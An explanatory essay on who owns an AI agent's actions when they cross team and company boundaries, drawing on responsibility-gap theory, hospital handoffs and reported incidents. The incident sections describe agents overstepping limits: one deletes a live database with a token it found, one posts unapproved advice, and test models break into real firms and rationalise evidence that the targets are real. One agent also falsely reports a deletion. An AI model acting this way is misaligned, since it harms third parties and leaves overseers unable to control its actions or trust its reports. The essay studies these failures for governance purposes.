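# Who owns an AI agent's action when it crosses team and system boundaries

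## What it means to own an agent's action

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans steps, acts through software tools and adjusts to the results. Businesses use agents to answer customers, write software, process insurance claims and, in some cases, move money. An agent often takes its instructions from one department, runs on another company's platform and changes records that a third party controls. When the result is wrong, several people may each have good reason to think preventing it was someone else's job. The owner of an agent's action, or action owner, holds the one named role that must answer for the action at a given moment and can stop or reverse it.

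The discussion below uses one invented case. A retailer's support department uses an agent to handle refunds. One vendor built the agent's underlying model, and another supplies the platform the agent runs on. A customer who has returned office chairs worth 4,800 dollars is owed a refund, but has pasted an old email into the ticket with somebody else's bank details at the bottom. The agent takes the account number from that email and instructs the finance department's payment tool to send the refund there. The tool sends the money to a stranger. The agent then closes the ticket and moves on to the next of the 2,000 refund requests it handles each day.

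The case is plausible. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, mentions a customer-service agent at the broadcaster SiriusXM that already has authority to issue refunds. According to the study, such an agent works in a loop of planning a step, taking it and observing the outcome. The language model does the planning. The software around it, known as the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the outcomes back to the model.

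In the refund case, the model produced a short text containing an amount and an account number. The harness turned that text into a request, and the payment tool carried it out and returned a confirmation. The confirmation was accurate, since the money had gone where the request sent it. A harness can also include checkpoints where the agent must wait for a person's approval, but nobody had set one for refunds of this size.

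### Five questions that sound like one

When the customer complains, someone at the retailer will ask who owns the mistake. That person may want to know who caused it, who authorised it, who must answer for it, who must repair it, or who pays for it.

Causal attribution means finding which agent, person or step produced an outcome. The refund had several causes. The customer pasted the email, and the model picked the wrong number. A support manager wrote instructions that never said where account numbers should come from. The finance team built a tool that doesn't compare the name on the refund with the name on the account. If any one of these had been different, the stranger would not have been paid. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, an essay on failures in large organisations, points out that passing this "but for" test only makes a person one causal factor among many. To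 single somebody out as *the* cause, we must also judge what we could expect of a person in that position. Sometimes even that judgement doesn't identify one person. Reid and colleagues describe harms that emerge from many individually reasonable steps, where an investigator can point only to all the participants together.

Principal attribution means identifying the principal, the person or organisation on whose authority the agent acted. The head of support had approved the agent for refunds, and finance had given it access to the payment tool, but neither had approved this payment. An investigator can identify the faulty agent and still be unable to identify its principal, for instance because several teams shared the agent's login.

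Accountability is the duty to explain an outcome and accept its consequences, whoever caused it. The head of support, for example, may be accountable for the refund without having seen the ticket. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, cite a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations that found 113 distinct conceptions of accountability. They identify a relationship common to these conceptions, in which one party gives an account and another has the right to demand it, question it and impose consequences.

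To be accountable, an agent would have to give an account of its actions and accept the consequences. Cranefield and Oren want software agents to give accounts and demand them, and an agent that could report which line of the ticket held the account number would save an investigator a lot of time. But Reid and colleagues hold that an AI system can't accept consequences, because nobody can sanction it.

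Repair may fall to people who did nothing wrong. The customer still needs 4,800 dollars, which finance can send again this afternoon. Getting the first payment back requires cooperation from a bank and a stranger. Somebody also has to change the agent before the next ticket with a pasted email arrives. Cranefield and Oren, drawing on earlier work about public services, distinguish these remedies (redress for the person affected and a guarantee against repetition) from compensation and sanctions.

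The law partly determines who pays. Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm or take a penalty for it, though contracts between the retailer and its vendors may later shift the cost among them. A company can be liable for an error that none of its staff could have stopped, and a manager can be fully accountable for an error that costs her department nothing.

The owner of an agent's action has a duty to answer for it and enough authority to start the repair if it goes wrong. Naming an owner means that someone will respond when an error happens, but it doesn't settle who caused the error or who finally bears the cost.

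### The boundaries an action crosses

The payment request passed from one team to another. Support and finance work for the same company, under a chief executive who can overrule both, but each team could reasonably have assumed that the other was checking account numbers.

Oversight and control are weaker between companies. The retailer can't inspect how the model company trained its model, and it has little more than a contract to go on in predicting what the platform will do. It also can't take money back from a stranger's account. Reid and colleagues call this last difficulty cross-boundary irreversibility. Once an agent has committed its organisation to something outside, undoing it takes cooperation, a contractual dispute or the courts, all of which are slow.

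The boundary between an agent and a tool is easy to miss because it can fall within a single team. Very little information crosses it. The payment tool received an amount, an account number and a valid credential, but not the ticket, so the finance department, which owns the tool, couldn't see that the account number came from a pasted email. The request looked to finance like something support had approved, while the confirmation looked to support like finance's approval.

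### How far a deployer's control reaches

The retailer is the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work in its own processes. How much it can do depends on who else is involved. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

| Tier | Who makes the rules | What the deployer can control | What lies beyond its control |
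|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs every agent | Every agent's goals, permissions, records and shutdown | Little, though a vendor may have to carry out some of the controls |
| Federated governance | Several organisations accept shared rules | Its own agents, and the terms it agrees to | Other members' agents, which it can't inspect or redesign |
| Open environments | Nobody governs the whole | Its own agents' tools and permissions, and whether to take part at all | Who the other side is and what it wants |

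The refund agent starts under singular governance. Its vendors don't change that, because the scheme treats a company and its AI vendor as joint deployers of one agent. This simplifies classification but somewhat overstates the retailer's control, since the retailer still can't look inside the model. The scheme also lets "organisation" mean a division or even a team, if it has its own governing authority. If finance put an agent in front of the payment tool, with its own rules about what to pay, the two departments would be under federated governance even though they belong to the same company.

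The customer can also change which kind of governance applies. Suppose an AI browser filed the ticket on the customer's behalf. If the customer has logged in, accepted the terms of use and can be relied on to keep to them, the two agents share some rules. Otherwise the refund agent is in an open environment, where Reid and colleagues advise assuming that any counterparty may be hostile. They warn that companies may wrongly class such systems under singular governance. That mistake is easy to make because the change happens without anyone at the retailer deciding anything. The retailer can still narrow the refund agent's job to limit the harm a hostile ticket can do.

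Some of this is a forecast. As of mid-2026, the industry consultations behind the framework had found no organisations deliberately connecting agents across several business functions. The customer-facing agents they found mostly had narrow, high-volume jobs, fairly similar to the refund agent's.

### Responsibility gaps and many hands

A responsibility gap arises when someone should answer for an outcome but nobody is clearly placed to do so. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that we can justly hold people responsible only for what they control. This works well enough for an ordinary machine. The manual describes what the machine will do, and the operator accepts responsibility by using it. If the machine doesn't behave as described, responsibility returns to the manufacturer.

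The usual way of assigning responsibility fails when a machine keeps learning in use. Matthias gives the example of an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, at considerable cost to the business. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the elevator had changed its own settings since installation. Matthias concluded that nobody has enough control over such machines to be responsible for what they do. Society could give them up, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or face this gap in responsibility.

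The refund fits this argument only in part. Even if the agent learns nothing on the job, nobody could have predicted that this particular ticket would go wrong, but anyone could have predicted that some would. Thompson makes much the same point about executives who plead ignorance. They can be responsible for a subordinate's lapse they didn't foresee if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. An agent that handles 2,000 refunds a day and is right 99.9 per cent of the time still gets about two wrong every day. A retailer that knows this and sets no limit on payments has made a choice that somebody there can answer for.

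The obvious fix, having a person check every decision, can defeat the purpose of using a machine. Matthias discussed a machine that diagnoses lung cancer where no senior pathologist is available, and argued that if every machine had an expert on hand, nobody would need the machine. Similarly, spending two minutes on each of 2,000 daily refund requests would take about 67 hours a day. Checking only the large refunds would take much less time.

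The other half of the difficulty is that many people are involved. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the "problem of many hands": so many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. Thompson argued that blaming whoever is at the top, or everyone collectively, distorts the idea of responsibility, and preferred to ask what each official caused and willed, and to test their excuses one at a time. The later essay rejects a common excuse, that someone else would have done it anyway, because if it clears one person, it eventually clears everybody. The model company might well use this excuse, arguing that any rival's model would have misread the ticket too.

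Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, connect the two lines of thought. Bureaucracies and corporations, they argue, could produce gaps without any learning machines, and AI adds new versions. They also divide the gap into four:

- A culpability gap opens when something goes wrong and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse, so that nobody deserves blame.
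- A moral accountability gap opens when people can't explain to one another why a system did what it did. The support worker on the phone to the customer is in this position.
- A public accountability gap opens when a public body can't explain its decisions to citizens. The retailer doesn't face it, but a tax office would if its contractor refused to disclose how the refund software worked.
- An active responsibility gap opens when people who build or use a system don't see their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to meet it. Support and finance each left the account check to the other.

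Some philosophers think responsibility gaps don't matter much. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss an argument by Simpson and Müller, who observe that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. We accept this, and Simpson and Müller think we can accept it of AI too, provided the failure rate is as low as technology allows and designers also minimise the risk to each individual. The reply is that people still disagree about what counts as reasonable care with AI, so the argument comes close to assuming what it needs to prove.

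For a 4,800-dollar refund, though, the bridge view has considerable advantages. The retailer can decide how many wrong payments it will tolerate, set money aside and reimburse customers quickly without blaming anyone. Somebody still has to set that limit and notice when the agent exceeds it. Thompson similarly proposes to address the problem of many hands by appointing overseers in advance who have the knowledge and independence to find faults in how an organisation works, and holding them accountable for getting those faults fixed.

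### What is new about agents

Much of this is ordinary management. Reid and colleagues list practices that organisations developed for people and can extend to agents, such as giving each role only the permissions it needs, keeping audit trails, checking suppliers, and preventing any one actor from both initiating and approving a serious action. The refund agent did both, which few finance departments would let a clerk do.

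Other features of agents have no good precedent. An agent works so fast that by the time the customer complains, it may have handled several thousand more tickets. It also comes in identical copies, so every copy of the refund agent is liable to misread pasted emails in the same way, while a clerk's misreading is limited to that clerk. One correction can also reach all the copies. Copies can be short-lived, and the one that sent the money may be gone by noon, leaving only whatever record the retailer kept.

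The threat of dismissal or a lawsuit also doesn't restrain an AI agent as it does an employee. Companies are hard to punish too, but as Thompson notes, a court can fine a company whether or not we regard it as a moral agent. An AI agent has no money to lose, so any pressure to be careful has to fall on a person or company that can do something about the agent's behaviour.

### Why hospitals are a useful comparison

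Hospitals face a version of this problem whenever one clinician passes a patient to another in a handoff, or handover. The Australian Council for Safety and Quality in Health Care defined this in 2005 as a "transfer of professional responsibility and accountability" for some or all of a patient's care, according to *An Evidence-Based, Nursing Handover Standard for a Multisite Public Hospital in Switzerland*. The receiving clinician gets both information about the patient and the duty to act on it. People who build agents tend to use the word "handoff" more narrowly. In Reid and colleagues' framework, a structured handoff is a fixed format for the data that one agent passes to another. A required field for a verified account number might have caught the error in the refund case, but it wouldn't have established who was now responsible for the refund.

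*Handoffs, safety culture, and practices* reports that the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, attributed at least 35 per cent of the most serious events to handoff errors in 2006. The comparison with AI agents is weakest at the receiving end, because a nurse taking over a patient can ask why the dose changed and refuse to go on until somebody explains, while the finance department's payment tool pays any correctly formatted request with a valid credential.

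## Incidents in which nobody clearly owned what an agent did

On 24 April 2026 an AI agent working on a different task sent a cloud company a request to delete a small business's live database. The request was correctly formatted and had a valid credential, so the company's system deleted the database. The case is unusually well documented because the business and the cloud company both published detailed accounts, which disagree about whose fault it was.

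### A token that could do too much

Jer Crane's company, PocketOS, makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company had given a routine task to Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data. To do so, it used a token, a string of characters that works as a password for software, which it had found in a file unrelated to the task. The volume held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds and seemed to remove the backups as well.

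PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses, and Crane writes that nobody there knew it could also delete data. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Crane holds two vendors responsible. Cursor's advertised safeguards against destructive actions didn't work. Railway let a single request delete live data without asking for confirmation, and it kept the backups in the same volume as the data. Crane postponed the question of the model's share of the blame and contacted a lawyer. He wrote less about PocketOS's own part. The company had left a powerful token where an agent could find it, and the latest backup it could restore by itself was three months old.

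Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The request carried a valid token, so Railway's system treated it like any other automated instruction. The token gave access to everything in the account. Abdelwahab points out that Railway also offered narrower tokens, but concedes that its interface didn't make the choice obvious. A person who deleted the same volume from Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion sent directly by software took effect immediately.

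Crane writes that nobody could limit a token by operation, environment or resource, but Abdelwahab describes tokens limited to one project, or even to one environment within it. Those limits control where a token works. PocketOS needed a token that could change web addresses but not delete data, and Abdelwahab describes nothing that would allow this except a login route for outside apps.

Any of the three companies could have prevented the loss. PocketOS was relying on Cursor's safeguards, and Railway was relying on its customers to pick the right token. Railway had the best opportunity because a delay on deletions works whatever the agent does and whether or not anyone has noticed the token. It has since added that 48-hour delay to direct instructions and the deletion of backups, and it promised to review its token screens. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire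 database gets their data* describes this as an apparent admission of "some culpability".

Railway also recovered the data, but for more than 30 hours it couldn't tell Crane whether it would. Crane had alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes in a public post on X. Reid and colleagues advise a company to work out where its own control ends before it deploys an agent. PocketOS found this out on a Friday afternoon, after its customers' bookings were gone. It had no agreed way to get an answer from Railway, the only company that could restore them.

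When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and it listed the rules it had broken. This explanation, which newspapers reported, is weak evidence of why the agent acted. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises taking such details "with a grain of salt" because they come from the chatbot itself. A model's later explanation is new text, which may not match whatever produced the action.

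### Amazon's "user error"

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, had a smaller accident in mid-December 2025, and Amazon gave a much simpler account of who was at fault. AWS engineers had let Kiro, the company's own coding agent, make changes to a system that customers used. Kiro deleted the environment it was working in and began rebuilding it, causing a 13-hour interruption, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, citing the *Financial Times*. Amazon replied that the event affected a single service, a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. It blamed "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls.

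In the *Financial Times* article *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*, Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts, but the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". According to The Decoder, the AI tools reportedly had the same permissions as a human operator, and nobody else had to review the change. The action stayed within the company but crossed from a developer's tool into a live service.

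Amazon has a point that the same fault could have occurred with any developer tool, or with an engineer typing commands by hand, because overly broad permissions are dangerous whoever holds them. But "broader than expected" also suggests that the engineer didn't know what the agent could do, and that somebody else had set up the permissions. Calling the incident "user error" puts the fault on the last person in the chain, and Amazon's statement didn't say whose job it was to set the permissions.

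Amazon responded with mandatory peer review, which requires a second person to approve access to live systems. The new rule applies to everybody, which suggests the company didn't think one engineer's slip was the whole problem. The Stack's *AWS adds safeguards, denies AI agent caused outage* quotes a senior Amazon employee who told the *Financial Times* that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". If that's right, Thompson's reply to executives who plead ignorance applies here too, and some of the responsibility belongs to whoever decided that agents could work on live systems without review.

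The employee described more than one outage, but Amazon calls the report of a second event at AWS "entirely false". Outsiders can't tell who is right, because Amazon never published its internal report and the newspaper relied on four unnamed sources, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

### Advice that nobody had approved

Unlike Kiro, which changed a system directly, an agent at Meta caused a security incident in March 2026 by writing a message. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used the in-house agent to analyse it. The agent then posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval, according to internal documents seen by The Information. TechYes' *Meta rogue ai agent security incident* (2026) reports that the answer was meant only for the engineer.

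A second employee followed the advice, which was wrong. For nearly two hours, unauthorised employees could reach systems that held sensitive company and user data, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating and said that nobody had mishandled user data.

Meta's spokesperson stressed that the agent had made no technical changes itself and that the employee dealing with it knew it was a bot, according to Briefly's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*. So the change that exposed the data must have gone through on a human's access, and that person could have checked the advice first. This is a fair argument for giving the second employee some of the blame, but it doesn't cover the engineer or the team that ran the agent tool. Even knowing that a bot wrote the answer, the second employee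 might well have assumed that the person who asked the agent for it had also read it, since engineers answer each other's questions on the forum.

Three people or teams could have stopped this. The engineer could have read the draft if the tool had held it back, the team that built the tool could have made it do so, and the second employee could have asked somebody. In hospital terms, the exchange transferred information but not responsibility. The engineer hadn't agreed to give the advice, but the second employee treated it as advice that someone had given. The spokesperson's quoted remarks address harm and blame but don't mention any change to the agent.

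### Tests that reached real companies

Before Anthropic releases its Claude models, it tests how well they can attack computer systems, using some tests built by outside firms. In a typical test, the model receives a fictional scenario and has to find a piece of secret text on another machine in a closed network. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that models taking tests built by a firm called Irregular had got onto the real internet and broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access. The machines did have access because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither company knew.

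Nobody had authorised access to these organisations, and in at least one case the model got further in by using the victim's credentials. But Anthropic had ordered an attack on a target that was supposed to be fictional. One model took data from a real company that shared the fictional target's name. Another published harmful software, which 15 real systems then ran. Anthropic tried to contact the victims, and the two it reached hadn't noticed anything.

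The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to step in, but these runs each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic acknowledged that both it and Irregular could have checked the connections beforehand, monitored the tests live and read the logs more carefully. Irregular began its own investigation, and Anthropic said it would approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

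In that sentence, unlike in the other companies' statements, Anthropic took on the repair without waiting to settle who had caused the problem and without claiming that it alone had. The "as if" also leaves room for a later argument with Irregular about fault or money.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had apparently mistaken the real systems for part of the exercise. Six weeks later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) partly withdrew this account. It found that the models had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and had been willing to do harm to finish the task. When researchers reran parts of one test with stronger hints that the targets were real, the model involved, Claude Mythos 5, kept taking harmful actions and stopped only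 when the evidence was unambiguous. The revision affects who is responsible, because a shared misunderstanding about network settings implicates both companies, while a flaw in how a model weighs evidence points to the company that trained it.

Anthropic also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. The same caution applies to the Cursor agent's confession at PocketOS.

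According to the assessment, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but believed it was a permitted target. The original instructions had never listed which systems were in bounds, and the model attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. In a fourth incident, which the July review had missed, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task. Anthropic has studied this case less closely than the others, but an agent that can't stop and hand the problem to a person can only choose among the other actions available to it.

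By the end of August, Anthropic had paused its outside cybersecurity tests and restarted them under new rules, which it describes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Test builders must verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, confirm that the task is solvable and state what the model may and may not touch. They must also phrase the limits as instructions, so that the model reads "You should not access the internet" instead of a claim about the network that may be false. A live monitor ends the run and alerts a person if the model breaks these limits. Anthropic has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an AI evaluation organisation, with access to transcripts and staff. Until that investigation is finished, most of what outsiders know about these incidents comes from Anthropic, whose models caused them.

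### Agents with owners who weren't asked

In each of these cases it was unclear beforehand, or in dispute afterwards, who was in charge. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, describe an experiment in which every agent had an owner from the start. The owner was the person who configured the agent, controlled the machine it ran on and could withdraw its permissions. Anyone else who dealt with the agent was a non-owner. (This is ownership of the agent as a whole, while an action owner answers for a particular action.)

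The experiment's six agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to tools, memory and messaging services. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent could run any command on its own virtual machine and rewrite its own instructions. The agents used email and chat, where non-owners could reach them as easily as owners could. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave.

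The agents did most of what non-owners asked, as long as the request didn't look harmful. One gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with that person, and then the contents of nine unrelated messages. Another refused to give out a Social Security number from its owner's mail, but disclosed it, along with a bank account number, when the researcher asked for the whole email. The email requested reimbursement for returned shoes, which closely resembles the retailer's ticket.

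An agent called Ash asked for approval before resetting its entire email setup, but it asked a researcher who didn't own it instead of its owner. The researcher had emailed Ash a made-up password as a secret and later wanted the email deleted. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it proposed the reset. It asked twice, the researcher agreed both times, and Ash went ahead. Its owner learned of this afterwards and had to reinstall the mail system by hand. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the owner could still see the email on the mail provider's website.

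Requiring an agent to get confirmation before any destructive step would have changed nothing here, because Ash got confirmation twice from someone with no authority over the account. Ash's report was also false, so an owner who read only its messages would have believed the deletion had worked. Shapira and colleagues found the same mismatch between an agent's report and the state of the system in several cases.

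They place their agents at level two on a scale of autonomy from zero to five. A level-three agent would recognise when a situation is beyond its competence and hand control to a person. Their agents kept asking for detailed instructions for ordinary tasks, even when told to work independently, but were poor at noticing when a request needed the owner's permission.

After the leak of the reimbursement email, Shapira and colleagues ask whether responsibility for the harm lies with the person who requested the emails or with whoever created the agent without adequate safeguards. They leave the question to lawyers, policymakers and other researchers. By "responsibility" they mean the accountability of people and institutions, which rules out blaming the agent. Part of the answer seems easier than they suggest. Somebody chose to give these agents unrestricted access to their machines, and can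 answer for that choice whatever a court would decide about the person who requested the emails.

An exercise of this kind shows that a failure is possible but provides very little evidence of how often it happens. The researchers were experts looking for weaknesses, and one successful attempt was enough for a case study. Shapira and colleagues state that they weren't trying to estimate failure rates. The software was at an early stage, its scheduled tasks often failed to run, and people prompted most of what the agents did. Few businesses would knowingly give an agent that talks to strangers so much power over its own machine. The study also describes five attempts that failed, including one in which an agent refused to help forge an email.

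### What was missing

Most of the remedies that Railway, Amazon and Anthropic announced narrow what an agent can do, slow it down or add a check. These changes are sensible, and some would have prevented the incidents that led to them, but none makes one role responsible for what an agent does after it crosses a boundary. The table sorts the failures by what was missing, and most cases appear in several rows.

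| What was missing | Where it was missing |
|---|---|
| A named owner | **Meta:** nobody had approved the reply that a colleague acted on. **PocketOS:** nobody was keeping track of what the stored token could do. **Claude tests:** each company was unaware that the network was open, and Anthropic names nobody whose job it was to check. |
| Authority that matched the task | **PocketOS:** a token for web addresses could delete a database. **AWS:** an engineer's permissions were broader than expected. **Ash:** a non-owner could approve the loss of the owner's email setup. |
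| A transfer of context | **Meta:** the advice arrived without the engineer's judgement of it. **PocketOS:** Railway received a valid token and no sign of what the task was. **Claude tests:** the models had a false description of the network and no list of permitted targets. |
| A route for escalation | **AWS:** no second person had to review the change. **PocketOS:** the founder raised the alarm on social media. **Claude tests:** one model tried to abort its task and couldn't. |
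| A usable record | **Ash:** the agent reported a deletion that hadn't worked. **PocketOS:** the only account of the agent's reasons came from the agent, after the event. **Claude tests:** full transcripts existed, but months passed before anyone found the break-ins in them. |

These incidents are a skewed sample. The public knows about PocketOS because its founder was angry enough to write a long post, and about AWS and Meta because insiders or internal documents reached reporters. Anthropic looked for incidents only after its competitor OpenAI disclosed a similar one. Its first search covered about 141,000 test runs and missed a case. A later search of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. Few companies keep such records or have a reason to publish what they find in them. The Meta entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, is based on a single news report.

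All four companies are technology companies, and their accidents were conspicuous or embarrassing enough to make news. The sample leaves out agents that a named owner stopped in time and unowned agents that did no harm. Without those cases, nobody can estimate how much a missing owner raises the risk of an accident. The sample would probably also miss an incident like the retailer's 4,800-dollar refund, since finance would pay the customer again and the stranger who received the money would have little reason to report it.

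## How responsibility is lost when patients and results change hands

The agent incidents came to light one at a time, usually because something had gone badly wrong. Hospital records also include the cases that went well, so researchers can count both. In *Timely Follow-Up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting*, Singh, Thomas and colleagues (2009) followed every critical imaging result sent over eight months to outpatient clinicians at a veterans' hospital in Houston and its five satellite clinics. They checked whether anyone acted on each one.

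The hospital's electronic record system was advanced for its time. When a radiologist saw something that needed action, such as a possible tumour, the system alerted the clinician who had ordered the scan. The alert appeared when the clinician logged on, and it disappeared once the clinician opened it or after two weeks.

Of 123,638 imaging studies, 1,196 produced an alert. Four weeks after each alert, the researchers checked the patient's record for any response, such as a referral or a further test. If they found none, they usually telephoned the clinician, who might have acted without recording it. That left 92 alerts (7.7 per cent) that nobody had followed up. In half of these cases, the clinician took the right step within a week of the researchers' call. Over the following months, 26 of the 92 patients received a new diagnosis, which was cancer in 11 cases.

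Opening the alert made little difference to whether clinicians followed up a result. They failed to follow up 7.3 per cent of results when they had opened the alert and 9.7 per cent when they hadn't, a gap that chance could explain. Clinicians could learn of a result without opening the alert, for instance by reading the report during a visit. More than three-quarters of the results that weren't followed up had been opened. Like this hospital's records, an agent platform's log that marks a warning as "read" shows that someone opened it, but not that anyone acted on it.

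### Two doctors and one result

The system alerted whoever ordered the scan. If that was a trainee, a specialist or a stand-in, it also alerted the patient's regular doctor as a safeguard. Singh and colleagues counted a result as followed up if either person acted.

Clinicians missed 6.6 per cent of the results that went to one person and 8.7 per cent of those that went to two. If two people each missed 6.6 per cent of results independently, both would miss the same result less than half a per cent of the time.

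Medical researchers usually report such a comparison as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the number of times it happened divided by the number of times it didn't. With two recipients there were 53 misses and 554 follow-ups, or odds of about 0.096. With one recipient there were 39 misses and 550 follow-ups, or odds of about 0.071. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.35, where 1 would mean no difference.

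A ratio of 1.35 could easily be chance in a sample this size. Singh and colleagues then adjusted for other things that affect follow-up, including the type of scan, the kind of clinician who ordered it and whether the radiologist had also telephoned. The ratio rose to 1.99, about twice the odds of a miss (95 per cent confidence interval 1.06 to about 3.5), so the data fit anything from a tiny effect to a very large one.

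The hospital sent a second alert only when someone other than the regular doctor had ordered the scan, and those people may lose track of results more often regardless of how many others are alerted. Trainees, for example, worked in the clinic for at most a day every two weeks. This makes it hard to tell whether having a second recipient makes the first one careless. Adjusting for the kind of clinician removes some of this problem, but who ordered the scan and how many people got the alert are too closely linked to separate completely.

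There is also some direct evidence. Only seven of the clinicians the researchers telephoned said that following up the result was somebody else's job, but they said it without being asked. Singh and colleagues suspect that the regular doctor and the one who ordered the scan each assumed the other was dealing with it, much as support and finance did with the account number in the refund case. Their first recommendation is that every hospital publish a rule that sets out which of the two must act.

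Clinicians missed follow-up on 3 of 206 results when the radiologist telephoned as well as sending the alert, compared with 84 of 745 when the alert was the only prompt. But radiologists called mainly about emergencies, which doctors would probably have hurried to deal with anyway. A radiologist who calls also knows whether anyone picked up, which would be an advantage for less urgent results too.

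### Messages to people who had left

Veterans' hospitals investigate serious delays with a root cause analysis, which reconstructs an event to find what in the organisation allowed it. *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays* (Powell, Sittig and colleagues, 2020) covers 88 of these analyses, all about late diagnoses in which computer systems played some part. Most of the patients had cancer. The median delay was six months among cases with enough detail to calculate it.

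In 34 of the 88 cases, the system sent a notice and nobody acted on it. In 18, staff were away and the hospital hadn't arranged adequate cover. One set of biopsy results went to a clinician on maternity leave. Imaging results went to a trainee doctor who had finished the rotation and left. Naming a substitute didn't always help. One covering clinician received more than 200 notices in a day and missed an abnormal result among them.

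In 11 cases it was unclear who was supposed to follow up. In one, a regular doctor and a specialist both received a patient's biopsy results, and neither followed up as needed. These cases support the suspicion about double alerts without relying on an odds ratio. They don't show how common the problem is, because hospitals can investigate only the delays they notice, and Powell and colleagues had no count of the results that staff handled properly.

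The record system had no information that the resident was gone, so it sent the result to the resident's address, which was still valid. A company that sends its agents' warnings to a named employee can expect the same problem when that employee changes jobs, unless someone is assigned to keep the names up to date.

### Admitted but not yet moved

A patient is harder to hand over than a test result, because the patient has a history, a provisional diagnosis and several tests under way. Risk managers at Israeli hospitals reported that communication errors occurred mainly between intensive care and general wards and between emergency departments and wards, according to *Improving Patient Safety in General Hospitals Using Structured Handoffs*.

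Responsibility can be lost when an emergency doctor decides to admit a patient but the ward has no free bed. The patient then waits in the emergency department for hours or even days, which hospitals call boarding. The emergency doctors have made their decision and have new arrivals to see, while the ward's doctors may not have met the patient yet.

Smith, Buzalko and colleagues (2018) write in *Evaluation of a Novel Handoff Communication Strategy* that doctors on both sides are often unsure when responsibility passes from one to the other, so nurses don't know whom to tell if a boarding patient gets worse. They recorded telephone handoffs at a large American teaching hospital and found that the two doctors confirmed a plan for where the patient should go in only 42 per cent of 110 calls. The hospital then made the ward team responsible from the moment the admission order went into the system.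 This is close to what we can call acceptance, the recorded moment at which the receiver takes over responsibility, but an order can go in before anybody from the ward has looked at the patient.

*Dropping the baton* (Horwitz, Meredith and colleagues, 2009) surveyed doctors and physician assistants at another teaching hospital about harm that followed poor communication during this transfer. Of the 139 who replied, 40 recalled a patient who had suffered harm or a near miss. They described 36 incidents, and six patients had to move from a ward to intensive care. The survey asked only about communication, but people also blamed crowding, boarding, difficulty finding out which doctor was responsible, and uncertainty about who should follow up. Almost half of the staff didn't reply, and those with a bad experience may have been more likely to reply, so 40 out of 139 is a poor guide to how often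 such incidents happen.

*Waiting for a bed, but not for care*, from the U-M Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation, describes a study of 56 American hospitals that the medical journal *JAMA* published in August 2026. Of the boarding patients, 23 per cent waited at least four hours before an inpatient team took over their care, and many of those waited 12 or even 24 hours. Some hospitals consistently made the handover in under four hours. Alex Janke, one of the study's lead authors, thinks the difference depends on how a hospital organises the work as well as how full it is, and says that where things go well, "the work has been assigned". That's plausible. As epocrates points out, the researchers collected no data on what happened to the patients, so the study doesn't measure any harm from the delays.

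Responsibility for a patient can transfer before the patient moves. At the University of Michigan's hospital, inpatient doctors come down to the emergency department and take charge of patients there without waiting for a bed.

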